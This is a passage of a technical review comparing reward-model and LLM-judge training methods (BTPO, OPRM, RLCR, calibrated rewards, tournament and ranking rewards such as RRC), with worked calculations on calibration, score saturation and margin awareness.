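| GRAM | 68.7 | 50.2 | 81.0 |
| GRPO, pairwise verdict | 64.7 | 52.2 | 53.7 |
| GRPO, pointwise scores | 59.3 | 50.0 | 52.4 |
| BTPO, main text | 70.4 | 61.4 | 85.4 |
| BTPO, appendix | 70.4 | 60.1 | 87.6 |

The paper gives two sets of figures for BTPO with this model. The 61.4 and 85.4 in the main text match the appendix's figures for Llama-3.2-3B on instructions and Qwen2.5-3B on maths, so they may be copying errors. BTPO beats the discriminative model in maths by either 0.9 or 3.1 points, depending on the table.

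According to the appendix, BTPO beat the discriminative model in all 12 combinations of base model and dataset. The gain averaged 2.5 points on helpfulness and harmlessness, 1.9 on instructions and 5.1 on maths. Many of the individual gains are small next to the sampling error, which is about 1.4 points for an accuracy of 70% on 1,000 pairs. I still think this is the paper's most convincing result, because BTPO did better in every comparison and the baseline clearly works.

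With all four base models, the pairwise GRPO baseline scored between 50.0% and 53.7% on maths, and the pointwise one scored exactly 50.0% on instructions. Feng and colleagues raised accuracies below 50% to 50%, so a reported 50.0% could mean that the judge did worse than chance. Frequent ties could be enough to push a pointwise judge below chance, if ties count as errors.

GRAM compares two responses without reasoning and got 81.0% on the same maths pairs, so the pairwise format can't explain the 53.7%. It seems more likely that the reinforcement learning failed. Neither the baselines nor BTPO had a supervised warm-up, in which a judge first imitates good examples of reasoning and learns the output format. The comparison is fair in that respect, and not needing a warm-up is a real advantage for BTPO. But from the first training step, BTPO reads a graded probability directly, while the baselines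 have to learn to write a verdict or score that a script can parse. The paper has no baseline that keeps BTPO's yes/no question and replaces only the likelihood with a simpler reward, so it's hard to say how much of the gap the likelihood explains.

*IRPM* (ICML 2026) also trains pointwise judges by reinforcement learning, but it samples several evaluations of each response, preferred and rejected, and compares the two groups. The pointwise baseline here uses J1's simpler rule, which compares one pair of written scores at a time.

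### The comparison with RM-R1

To answer the objection about warm-up, Feng and colleagues also tested RM-R1 (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a judge that had one. Chen, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on about 8,700 reasoning traces from stronger models, then trained them with GRPO, using a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. They prompted the judge to write criteria for chat questions, and to solve maths and coding questions itself before comparing the answers.

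The 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 scored 62.7%, 52.2% and 55.0% on Feng and colleagues' datasets. Further fine-tuning on each dataset raised only the maths score, to 55.9%. Feng and colleagues conclude that earlier generative judges fail because they neglect preference modelling, and that presenting the task as text generation isn't enough.

I'm not convinced by RM-R1's near-chance score on school and competition maths. The same model scores 85.2% on RewardBench and 70.2% on RM-Bench, and its training data included 10,000 maths preference pairs. The prompt may partly explain the low score. Feng and colleagues' pairwise template leaves out the detailed instructions about criteria, so if they also used it for RM-R1, the judge wasn't told to solve the problem first.

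RM-R1's ablation suggests that the missing warm-up isn't enough to explain chance-level results, at least in large models. With a 32-billion-parameter base, GRPO alone raised the RewardBench score from 85.8% to 89.5%. The full prompt raised it to 90.8%, and adding the warm-up raised it to 91.4%. On the reasoning category, the version without the warm-up scored higher, at 96.3% compared with 95.2%. However, Chen and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter model became unstable without a warm-up and that its reward dropped sharply near the end of training. Smaller models may well be more fragile, but the ablation doesn't include them.

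### Removing the misalignment weight

The ablation uses Llama-3.2-3B. Figures are again accuracies in per cent.

| Method | Helpful and harmless | Instructions | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative Bradley–Terry | 69.2 | 58.7 | 77.2 |
| The same, with traces written in advance | 69.1 | 59.6 | 78.1 |
| BTPO without the misalignment weight | 59.1 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| BTPO | 70.5 | 61.4 | 81.6 |

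Without the weight, accuracy falls by 19.5 points on maths, 11.4 on helpfulness and harmlessness and 2.9 on instructions. Feng and colleagues explain that the weight directs training to pairs the judge hasn't yet learned. They overstate the contrast with earlier reinforcement learning methods when they say those methods treat every pair alike. GRPO also stops training on pairs the judge always gets right, because all their traces earn the same reward.

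The drop may also be so large because removing $m$ changes the objective to maximising $\ln p^+ - \ln p^-$, which has no upper limit, since $\ln p^-$ can always fall further. The gradient of $\ln p^-$ is $\nabla p^- / p^-$, so a rejected response that already scores 0.001 still gets a strong push downwards. With the weight, this term becomes $\nabla p^- / (p^+ + p^-)$, which stays moderate as long as the preferred response scores well. The ablation therefore shows that this update needs its weight, but not that a Bradley–Terry likelihood beats other sensible rewards.

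The second row tests whether training improves the traces. The discriminative model gained at most 0.9 points when given traces written by the untrained Llama, and BTPO beat that version by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Training probably made the traces more useful, although BTPO also reads its score from a "Yes" token instead of a numerical output layer, which could account for some of the difference.

### Whether the scores saturate less

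Averaging over traces in the objective might produce more graded scores, but the paper doesn't test this. It reports only accuracies, and its appendices don't show the distribution of "Yes" probabilities before or after training. The largest gains are in maths, where extreme scores are usually appropriate, so accuracy could have improved without better score resolution.

The example traces in the appendices suggest that how extreme the scores are depends on the task. For a request to simplify $\sqrt{242}$, the model concludes in one trace that $11\sqrt{2}$ is correct and in the other that 22 is incorrect. After either conclusion, the probability of "Yes" is very likely to be close to 0 or 1. For a question about making cappuccino, the model rates the preferred answer's helpfulness 6 out of 10 and calls it "somewhat helpful". That conclusion doesn't settle a yes-or-no question, so the probability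 of "Yes" could easily be intermediate. A histogram of the scores on the helpfulness test set would show how common intermediate scores are.

Training optimises a likelihood based on the average over reasoning traces, but the test procedure uses greedy decoding, which generates only one trace. A single trace can hide a learned difference in how often two responses get favourable traces.

Anyone using such a judge to train a policy would also have to choose whether the reward is the average probability or its logarithm. Suppose three responses have averages of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. The likelihood gives a preference of 0.75 both for the first over the second and for the second over the third, so the two margins are equal. GRPO's advantages are 1.37, −0.39 and −0.98 if the rewards are the probabilities, and 1.22, 0 and −1.22 if they are the logarithms, which are the model's Bradley–Terry scores.

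## Models trained to output a distribution or a calibrated probability

BTPO fits human preferences, but its objective doesn't discourage saturated scores. Three other methods train or adjust the output itself. The Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model (OPRM) predicts a distribution over ratings. RLCR trains a reasoning model to write out a numerical confidence. Calibrated Decision Rewards adjusts a judge's probability to match observed frequencies, then trains a policy on the adjusted probability. Only RLCR's model reasons before giving its number, and its developers built it to answer questions, not to judge responses.

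### A distribution over nine ratings

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) introduces OPRM, a pointwise reward model that writes no reasoning trace. Its prompt contains the scoring criteria, the conversation and one response, and ends with "Score:". The predicted distribution of the response's quality is the next-token probabilities of the digits 1 to 9, rescaled to add up to 1.

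Training uses ordinary preference pairs. The model's preference probability is the chance that a rating drawn from the preferred response's distribution, $p_c$, is higher than one drawn independently from the rejected response's distribution, $p_r$. The loss is its negative logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln P(s_c > s_r) = -\ln \sum_{i=2}^{9} p_c(i) \sum_{j=1}^{i-1} p_r(j)$$

With three levels instead of nine, the calculation fits in a small table:

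| Level | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Normal | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Good | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The preferred response wins if it draws "normal" and the rejected response draws "bad", or if it draws "good" and the rejected response draws either lower level. This happens with probability 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.6 × (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.57, so the loss is 0.56. The draws tie with probability 0.30, and the rejected response wins with probability 0.13.

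The loss counts a tie as a failure. If two responses get the same distribution $p$, the preference probability is $(1 - \sum_k p(k)^2)/2$. This is zero when all the probability is on one rating and reaches its maximum of 0.44 when the nine ratings are equally likely. When the model doesn't distinguish between two responses, the loss is therefore lower for a wide distribution than for a narrow one.

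When the model can tell the two responses apart, the loss pushes their ratings in opposite directions. Moving 0.1 of the preferred response's probability from "normal" to "good" raises the preference probability by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, where 0.5 is the rejected response's probability of "normal". The paper concludes that training drives preferred responses towards 9 and rejected ones towards 1. But this effect fades once the two distributions stop overlapping. If the model puts all its probability on 6 for the preferred response and on 5 for the rejected one, the loss is already zero, as it is for 9 and 1. Like J1's rule, this loss rewards the right order but doesn't set how large the gap should be.

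The paper also presents the width of the distribution as a sign of uncertainty or of disagreement among annotators, but preference labels can't fully determine that width. If the first response is certainly "normal" and the second is "bad" with probability 0.7 and "good" with probability 0.3, the first wins 70% of the time. The first also wins 70% of the time if it is "good" with probability 0.7 and "bad" with probability 0.3 and the second is certainly "normal". The labels would look the same in both cases, even though a different response is the divisive one. The paper doesn't compare its widths with actual disagreement.

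### Anchoring the scale with quality labels

To give the ratings an absolute meaning, the paper labels each response good (ratings 7–9), normal (4–6) or bad (1–3). A first version of the loss counts only the rating pairs that match both labels. If the labels in the example above are "good" and "normal", only one combination counts, and the probability falls from 0.57 to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

On the nine-point scale, this version does not favor a 9 over a 7 for a good response paired with a bad one, because every combination puts the two responses in the right order. The final version, Region Flooding Tuning, widens the block of counted combinations into a triangle, which restores the incentive to move the two ratings apart.

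GPT-4o produced most of the labels by scoring each response on several dimensions, and people downgraded incorrect maths and code answers to "bad". The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of OPRM models built on Qwen2.5-32B with that of DeepSeek-GRM, which writes a critique before scoring.

| Model | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
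| OPRM | 91.3 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 75.6 | 74.2 |
| OPRM with quality labels | 88.9 | 64.6 | 67.3 | 74.8 | 73.9 |

These models have different base models and training data, so the table doesn't show that skipping the critique helps. Replacing OPRM's loss with the Bradley–Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter model is a fairer comparison, and it lowers accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points. The quality labels raised both PPE scores and lowered the other two, perhaps because GPT-4o's labels are noisy on questions whose answers can't be checked.

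Human labels helped more consistently. On role-play dialogues, where at least two experts had to agree on each label, adding the labels raised OPRM's pair accuracy from 74.4% to 75.8%. Using them to weight the loss of a Bradley–Terry model raised its accuracy from 73.8% to 75.3%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the labels rather than the choice of loss.

OPRM's reward is the probability-weighted mean of the ratings. Using the most likely rating instead lowered performance by 8.7 to 17.5 points, which the paper attributes mainly to ties. The effect is stronger with fewer levels. A classifier that picked one of the three quality levels averaged 54.3% over the four benchmarks, while one that used their weighted mean averaged 70.6%.

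### Whether OPRM's scores are better spread

The paper tests score spread on 100 responses that experts considered good and 100 that they considered bad. Without quality labels, OPRM generally scored the good responses above 5 and the bad ones below 5. With the labels, it generally scored the good ones 7–9 and the bad ones 1–3. The paper describes the scores as polarised and counts this as an improvement, which it is for a developer who wants a threshold for acceptable answers. But the test has no middling responses, so it can't show whether the scores distinguish small differences in quality.

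Two of the paper's examples are more informative. One pairs a correct solution to a geometry problem with an incorrect one. In the other, both responses choose the right answer to a grammar question, but the preferred one also explains why the other options are wrong.

| Model | Geometry: preferred, rejected | Gap | Grammar: preferred, rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPRM | 7.04, 3.63 | 3.41 | 8.08, 6.76 | 1.32 |
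| OPRM with quality labels | 8.06, 3.13 | 4.93 | 8.81, 8.14 | 0.67 |

The labels widened the gap between right and wrong answers and narrowed the gap between two right answers, as a margin-aware reward should. They may also have compressed real differences at the top of the scale. Two examples chosen by the developers aren't enough to show which effect is more common.

Calibration improved too. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average difference between the stated probability and the observed frequency, measured after grouping predictions into bins by stated probability. For predictions of the three quality levels on RewardBench, ECE fell from 26.7% for the original Qwen model to 10.6% for OPRM and 5.2% for the model trained with quality labels. The last model had an advantage because it had learned what the labels meant during training.

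OPRM reads its distribution over the score digits before the model writes any reasoning, so a reasoning trace can't determine the verdict beforehand. Nobody has shown that this distribution would stay wide if the model wrote an analysis first.

### Rewarding an honest confidence

RLCR, the method in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trains a model to reason, answer, write an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and then state a confidence between 0 and 1. Training uses a proper scoring rule, a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the stated probability is the true one.

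Let $q$ be the chance that the answer is right and $c$ the stated confidence. The Brier score is the squared error, $(1-c)^2$ if the answer is right and $c^2$ if it is wrong. Its expected value is

$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 = (c-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The second term doesn't depend on $c$, and the first is zero only when $c = q$. A reward for correctness alone doesn't depend on $c$ at all. If $c$ is instead the probability that a judge chooses "Yes", that reward favours an extreme value, as in the earlier calculation. With $q = 0.7$, the two incentives compare as follows:

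| $c$ | Expected Brier penalty | Expected right-or-wrong reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.210 | 0.58 |
| 0.98 | 0.288 | 0.69 |
| 1.00 | 0.300 | 0.70 |

The Brier penalty alone would have a loophole, because a model could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state a confidence of 0 and pay nothing. RLCR therefore adds the reward for correctness:

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - (c - \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}])^2$$

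When the model honestly reports the probability $q$ that its answer is correct, its expected reward is $q - q(1-q) = q^2$. This rises with $q$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. The logarithmic score is also proper, but here it can reward a deliberately wrong answer more than an honest guess. A guess with a 30% chance of being right would have an expected reward of $0.3 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.7\ln 0.7 \approx -0.31$, while a deliberately wrong answer would get 0. With the Brier score, the same guess has an expected reward of 0.09.

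The experiments used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, once on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and once on maths. AUROC again measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

| Training and source of confidence | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Maths ECE | Maths AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward, stated | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
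| Right-or-wrong reward, answer-token probability | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| RLCR, stated | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.67 |

Accuracy barely changed with RLCR, at 62.1% compared with 63.0% on HotpotQA and 72.7% compared with 72.9% in maths. The second row shows saturation. The paper explains that the model usually commits to an answer while reasoning, which inflates the token probabilities. Yet on HotpotQA, those inflated probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones slightly better than RLCR's well-calibrated confidence did.

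RLCR's gains shrank on unfamiliar tasks. After training on HotpotQA, its expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.21 on six other datasets, which is still large but much lower than the 0.46 from training with a right-or-wrong reward.

Sampling several analyses of the same answer improved the Brier score only modestly, because the stated confidence usually varied little between them. A single stated confidence is therefore more representative than a single verdict-token probability that jumps between 0.98 and 0.02. However, this test held the answer fixed, whereas a judge's verdict might change between analyses.

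*Beyond Binary Rewards* left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which may matter. *EmoCaliber* (2025), on recognising emotions in images, first combined the same Brier term with standard GRPO, and the model's confidence clustered above 0.9. The paper attributes this to the division amplifying minor differences in reward. Removing the division and switching to a log-likelihood term together fixed the problem.

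### From answers to preferences

*Beyond Binary Rewards* tested RLCR on question answering and maths, not on preference judging. Extending it to pairwise judging would be simple. The judge would name a winner and state its confidence, and the preference label would determine both parts of the reward.

In theory, training with a Brier term would counter saturation directly. In reinforcement learning, the judge writes its trace without seeing the label, whereas an annotator's explanation reveals it. If 70% of people prefer response A and nothing in the prompt shows which annotator is voting, A is the right verdict 70% of the time whatever the trace concludes. The expected Brier term is lowest at 0.7 after every trace, so one reading from a judge trained to the optimum would give the probability that a saturated judge gives only over many readings. Label smoothing instead caps confidence at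 the same level for every pair.

Most judges are still trained on the verdict alone. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that a verdict-only reward gives every token the same credit and makes no use of any written explanation of why a person preferred one response. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) instead used graded targets, fine-tuning judges to match the distribution of people's preferences rather than a single label, and reports better calibration and much less position bias.

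The judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives each of two responses a helpfulness score and also compares them. It earns 4 points for choosing the right side and loses points as its scores and comparison move away from the target values. The penalty is a Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors and in proportion to large ones. This trains the judge to match the size of the margin, not to report its confidence in the winner. The penalty also provides a learning signal when all the sampled verdicts in a group agree, which happened in 78% of groups. Here too the developers dropped the division by the standard deviation, to avoid amplifying small differences in the penalty.

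### A calibrated reward during policy training

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested whether a calibrated judge stays calibrated while a policy learns from it. Their judge is a 26-billion-parameter "decision model" from their company, FuturixAI, built on Qwen3.8-27B. It reads a maths problem and a response, then uses a trained output layer to give the probabilities of "correct" and "incorrect" without writing any reasoning. The judge runs once with the options in each order, and the average of the two results is the raw probability $p$.

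Platt scaling then converts $p$ into the reward:

$$r = \sigma\left(a \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right)$$

Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted $a = 1.036$ and $b = -0.556$ on 1,024 labelled responses from four other models, then froze both, so the calibration isn't updated as the policy changes. The adjustment is also small at the extremes. It changes 0.50 to 0.36 but 0.98 only to 0.97, so it wouldn't undo saturation.

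Qwen3-1.7B was trained for 100 steps with GRPO, without dividing by the standard deviation. The ordinary judge in the comparison uses the same base model, prompt and calibration procedure, but takes its probability from the next-token probabilities of the option letters. ECE and AUROC are computed on the 25,600 responses the policy wrote during each run.

| Reward | ECE | AUROC | Policy accuracy on MATH500 |
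|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 72.2% |
| Random | – | – | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge | 0.141 | 0.943 | 75.5% |
| Decision model | 0.074 | 0.956 | 76.8% |
| Answer key | – | – | 76.9% |

The decision model's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, while the ordinary judge's was 0.09 to 0.13 below. So the decision model's calibration held up reasonably well on a policy it wasn't trained on, and the policy didn't learn to exploit the model.

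Halving the calibration error did not clearly produce a better policy. The policies trained with the two judges differed by 1.3 points (95% interval −0.5 to 3.1). One likely reason is that much of each judge's error was a general underestimate, and GRPO cancels any shortfall shared by all responses in a group when it subtracts the group's mean reward. Another reason, which Agnihotri and Kapoor point out, is that the policy's eight answers were all right or all wrong in 57% of groups, which left little for either judge to distinguish.

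Both judges received Platt scaling, so the experiment tests the trained output layer more than calibration. It covers one small policy, one random seed and one subject, and no run used a judge that reasons. On the general preference pairs in RM-Bench, the decision model scored 89.1%, below the 95.1% scored by a discriminative reward model with 8 billion parameters.

Calibration also failed to transfer to harder problems. In a second experiment, the policy trained only on problems it usually got wrong. The judge's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were right. Its AUROC was still 0.89. On code, answers it scored above 0.9 were right only 74% of the time, and recalibrating on 100 labelled code examples reduced the ECE from 0.142 to 0.090. Like the vote model that Dadkhahi and colleagues fitted, this judge needs fresh labels when the task changes.

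The second experiment also tried a reward with finer gradations. The judge estimates which of a solution's $n$ steps contains the first error, and the solution earns credit for the steps before it:

$$\text{progress} = P(\text{no error}) + \sum_{k=1}^{n} P(\text{first error at step } k)\,\frac{k-1}{n}$$

A ten-step solution has a progress score of 0.7 if its first error is certainly at step 8, and 0.2 if the error is certainly at step 3. Grading against an answer key gives both solutions 0. Progress scores on failed attempts averaged 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.19, so they weren't bunched at the ends of the scale.

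Some evidence suggests that this spread reflects quality. The policy solved the problem 13.3% of the time when it restarted from just before the step the judge had flagged, and 6.9% of the time when it restarted from just after. Restarting before or after a randomly chosen step made no such difference. But adding half the progress score as credit for wrong answers raised MATH500 accuracy to only 75.7%, compared with 75.3% for the answer key alone, a difference within the noise.

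### Calibrated scores that don't separate responses

Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score shows why calibration and resolution are different goals. Group the responses by their score. Let $w_k$ be the share of responses in group $k$, $f_k$ their score, $o_k$ the frequency of approval among them and $\bar o$ the overall frequency. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k w_k(f_k - o_k)^2 - \sum_k w_k(o_k - \bar o)^2 + \bar o(1-\bar o)$$

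The first term is the calibration error. The second, which forecasters also call resolution, measures how much the approval rate varies between groups. The third is the same for every judge.

Take a set of responses in which people approve of half the responses 90% of the time and of the other half 50% of the time, and three judges that score them:

| Scores for the two halves | Calibration error term | Separation term | Brier score |
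|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| 0.90 and 0.50 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.170 |
| 0.99 and 0.05 | 0.105 | 0.040 | 0.275 |

The first judge is perfectly calibrated and gives every response the same score. The third has the widest spread and the worst Brier score. Under standard GRPO, the second and third judges produce identical advantages. The first produces no update, so a developer who chose between the first and third by Brier score would pick the one that can't train the policy.

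Confidence measures can also have similar calibration error but different resolution. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found ECEs of 0.036 for confidence stated in words and 0.043 for behavioural consensus, a difference well within the noise, but the consensus measure had more than twice the resolution in Murphy's sense. The pooled figures cover different questions for each measure, so the comparison isn't exact.

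Training for calibration may not improve separation either. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that before reinforcement learning, models mostly state one of a few high confidence values, with fewer than 5% of responses below 0.5. A calibration reward lowered ECE but did not raise AUROC, because the model mostly moved probability among the same few values. RLCR, however, did raise AUROC on HotpotQA, from 0.54 for the base model to 0.69. Its training data may have helped, because many questions had needed paragraphs removed, which made some clearly harder to answer than others.

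A preference judge could easily get stuck in the same way, because reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model writes. If the judge almost never outputs 0.6, it can't learn that 0.6 is the right confidence for a close pair. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) proposes replacing written numbers with differentiable readouts, which let the gradient of the squared error adjust the confidence directly, so the model doesn't have to sample a better value first.

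## Ranking-based rewards: replacing probabilities with comparisons

Unlike calibration, which changes the probability a judge outputs, ranking-based rewards use only the verdict. The judge compares responses in pairs, and a response's reward depends on which comparisons it wins. A verdict of "A" counts as one win whether its probability was 0.98 or 0.9999, so saturation does no direct harm and the judge can keep its reasoning trace. The number of opponents determines how many reward levels are possible, since a response in a group of eight can have from zero to seven wins.

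### Tournaments and Elo ratings

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced judges with 7 and 32 billion parameters that read exactly two responses, reason at length and name a winner, with no ties allowed. Reasoning helped most on questions with checkable answers. On RewardBench's reasoning category, the larger judge scored 98.3%, compared with 90.9% for a version trained on the same data to answer immediately. On hard chat, the version that answered immediately scored higher, 85.1% to 81.1%.

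The paper offers two ways to rank more than two responses. In a knockout tournament, random pairs meet and the winners advance, which takes $n-1$ comparisons. This identifies a winner for best-of-N but says little about the order of the rest. In a round robin, every response meets every other, and the results become Elo ratings, as in chess. When response $i$ beats response $j$, the standard update is

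$$R_i \leftarrow R_i + K(1 - E), \qquad E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

and $R_j$ falls by the same amount. $E$ is the chance of winning that the current ratings imply, which is a Bradley–Terry probability on a different scale. Beating a strong opponent therefore raises a rating more than beating a weak one. For choosing the best of eight maths solutions, Elo ratings beat the knockout by only 0.1 to 0.3 points.

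In the paper's reinforcement learning run, each of eight responses met four randomly chosen opponents, and the Elo ratings served as GRPO rewards. That makes 32 matches, four more than a full round robin of the 28 distinct pairs would have needed. The policy's accuracy on two sets of exam-style questions rose steadily. The paper doesn't compare this with training on token probabilities, so it's unclear whether ratings are the better reward.

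Elo's adjustment for opponent strength matters when responses face different opponents. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) compares each new response with the current best, median and worst, and warns that a raw win rate would then partly measure which opponents a response faced. It fits a Bradley–Terry model instead, which also preserves the granularity of the judge's ratings. The adjustment changes little in a complete round robin, because every response faces all the others.

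In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared several formats by training an 8-billion-parameter travel-planning agent with each. The win rates come from two language models that compared each agent's answers with those of a stronger model.

| Format | Comparisons per group of eight | Policy win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 16.4% |
| One anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
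| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9% |

The anchor is the policy's own greedy response, and every other response is compared only with it. Zhang and colleagues explain that comparing responses with a single anchor shows how far each one beats the anchor but misses subtle differences between two responses that both beat it. The seeded knockout uses the anchor comparisons to set the pairings, so that the best responses don't eliminate each other early.

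Pointwise scores can fail to separate responses even without saturating. As a policy improves, its responses become alike and their scores bunch together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9. When the judge scored the same responses repeatedly, the noise was about as large as the differences within the group. A policy trained with pointwise scores ended at 16.4%, no better than before training, while one trained with the full tournament method reached 41.8%. That gap can't be attributed to the format alone, because the pointwise judge saw only the final answers, while the tournament judge also saw the agent's reasoning and tool use.

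### Scoring the whole group in one call

*RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) evaluates all the candidate responses together instead of in pairs. Its 8-billion-parameter judge reads a written principle, the prompt and the responses, reasons about them, then gives each response a score from 1 to 5 and ranks them from best to worst. Ranking ten responses therefore takes one call instead of the 45 needed to compare every pair.

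The judge's training reward depends on how large its mistakes are. If the correct scores are 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two responses lowers the reward more than swapping the last two. The reward also gives partial credit for scores close to the correct ones and for matching their overall mean and variance. Unlike a reward for naming the winner, it gives the judge direct information about margins. However, the correct scores came from a consensus of four language models, so the margins reflect those models' judgments rather than people's.

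On Yu and colleagues' own benchmark, the judge scored 81.9%. Converting the training data to pairs lowered this to 73.2%, and switching off the reasoning lowered it to 73.9%. Seeing all the responses at once may help a judge apply one standard to the whole group.

The single call also has drawbacks. Eight responses can't all get different scores on a five-point scale, although the written ranking can separate those that tie. All the scores depend on one reasoning trace, so a misreading of the prompt can affect every one of them. The training setup also allowed only 2,048 tokens for the judge's entire prompt, which leaves at most about 200 for each of ten responses.

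### How RRC ranks a group

Ranking-based Reward Construction (RRC) appeared in August 2026. Wang and colleagues trained policies with both RRC and token-probability rewards, using the same reward models, which makes their comparison the most direct test of whether comparisons make better rewards than token probabilities. RRC is meant to meet the paper's two requirements for a reward, order preservation and margin awareness.

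The first version, self-competitive ranking, compares every pair of responses in the group and counts wins:

$$r(x, o_i) = \alpha \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}[o_i \succ o_j]$$

Here $o_i$ is a sampled response and $\alpha = 0.1$. A single reasoning trace can go wrong, so the judge can also compare each pair several times and take the majority verdict. Wang and colleagues use eight votes.

Majority verdicts can form a cycle. Suppose the judge votes eight times on each pair from four responses, A, B, C and D:

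- A beats B by 7–1.
- B beats C by 6–2.
- C beats A by 5–3.
- A, B and C each beat D by 8–0.

A, B and C now have two wins each. RRC breaks the cycle with a method based on the Kemeny rule, which selects the order that contradicts the fewest votes. Finding that order exactly is slow for large groups, so RRC accepts verdicts one at a time, starting with the widest majority, and skips any that would complete a cycle. In this example it accepts the three 8–0 results, then A over B, then B over C. Those last two imply A over C, so it discards the 5–3 verdict for C over A. The final order is A, B, C, D, which contradicts 8 of the 48 votes, the fewest possible.

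The reward is then $\alpha$ times the number of responses ranked lower, so the four responses get 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The paper's pseudocode applies this step even when the repair is switched off. It sorts the responses by wins and assigns rewards by position, so even responses with equal wins get different rewards.

With a reasoning policy, the format bonus of 1 outweighs the whole ranking. A badly formatted response ranked first out of eight gets 0.7, while a well-formatted one ranked last gets 1. Performance was stable for $\alpha$ between 0.05 and 0.5 but declined above 1, perhaps because the format bonus became too small to matter beside the ranking reward. Wang and colleagues suggest that a large $\alpha$ amplifies noise, but this is less likely because GRPO would cancel a uniform change of scale.

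### Even steps and uneven gaps

Ranking four responses without ties always produces the same GRPO advantages: 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These are exactly the advantages that true qualities of 10, 7, 4 and 1 would produce. In the earlier example with those qualities, saturated scores wrongly gave the third response a positive advantage.

Now suppose the qualities are 10, 9.9, 9.8 and 1. The correct advantages are 0.60, 0.58, 0.55 and −1.73. The saturated scores of 0.999, 0.998, 0.997 and 0.002 give 0.58, 0.58, 0.57 and −1.73, which nearly match. The ranking gives the third response an advantage of −0.45, so training discourages an answer nearly as good as the best.

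Wang and colleagues argue that RRC reflects margins because a much better response beats more competitors. But the difference in wins between two responses depends on how many others rank between them, not on how much better one is. Their appendix proves that GRPO gets the right advantages when the reward is a linear function of true quality, but a rank is linear in quality only if the responses are evenly spaced in quality.

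Ranking also gives every group an equally large update. The advantages for a group of eight always run from −1.53 to 1.53, even if the responses are almost identical and their order is mostly chance. GRPO has the same problem with tiny differences between saturated scores.

Randomness in the verdicts restores some information about margins. If the judge can't separate two responses, each wins about half the time, and their average rewards over many prompts are equal. If it prefers one of them 60% of the time, that response leads by 0.2 wins on average, compared with 0.8 for a 90% preference. Majority voting makes the order more reliable but shrinks the contrast between close and clear comparisons. With eight votes and ties split evenly, a response preferred 60% of the time wins 71% of the time, and one preferred 90% of the time wins almost always, so the average leads become 0.42 and 0.99.

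RRC could keep more of the margin by adding up vote shares instead of majority verdicts. For the four responses above, the advantages would be:

| Reward | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of majority wins | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| RRC's repaired order | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Sum of vote shares | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.43 | −1.71 |

Vote shares don't need correcting when preferences form a cycle, because the cycle only brings the totals closer together. Vote shares also keep D well below the rest. Wang and colleagues didn't test this version. It would still measure how consistently the judge prefers a response, which is not quite the same as how much better the response is.

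### Fixed anchors

RRC's second version, anchor-guided ranking, compares each response with $n$ anchor responses $a_1, \dots, a_n$, which a fixed reference policy wrote before training:

$$r(x, o_i) = \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[o_i \succ a_k]$$

With eight anchors there are nine possible rewards, and responses can tie. If the anchors are all worse than A, B and C but better than D, the first three get 0.8 and D gets 0. These rewards fit well if the responses' qualities are 10, 9.9, 9.8 and 1, but the first three would also tie if the qualities were 10, 7, 4 and 1. The rewards separate responses only when an anchor lies between them or when they are close enough to an anchor for the verdict to vary.

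GRAM has the same difficulty with its single reference response. Its reference changes with the policy, while RRC's anchors stay fixed. Wang and colleagues argue that fixed anchors keep the reward stable, because anchors from the current policy would improve during training and lower the reward of a response that hadn't changed. But if the policy improves until all eight responses beat all eight anchors, every reward is equal and the group provides no ranking signal.

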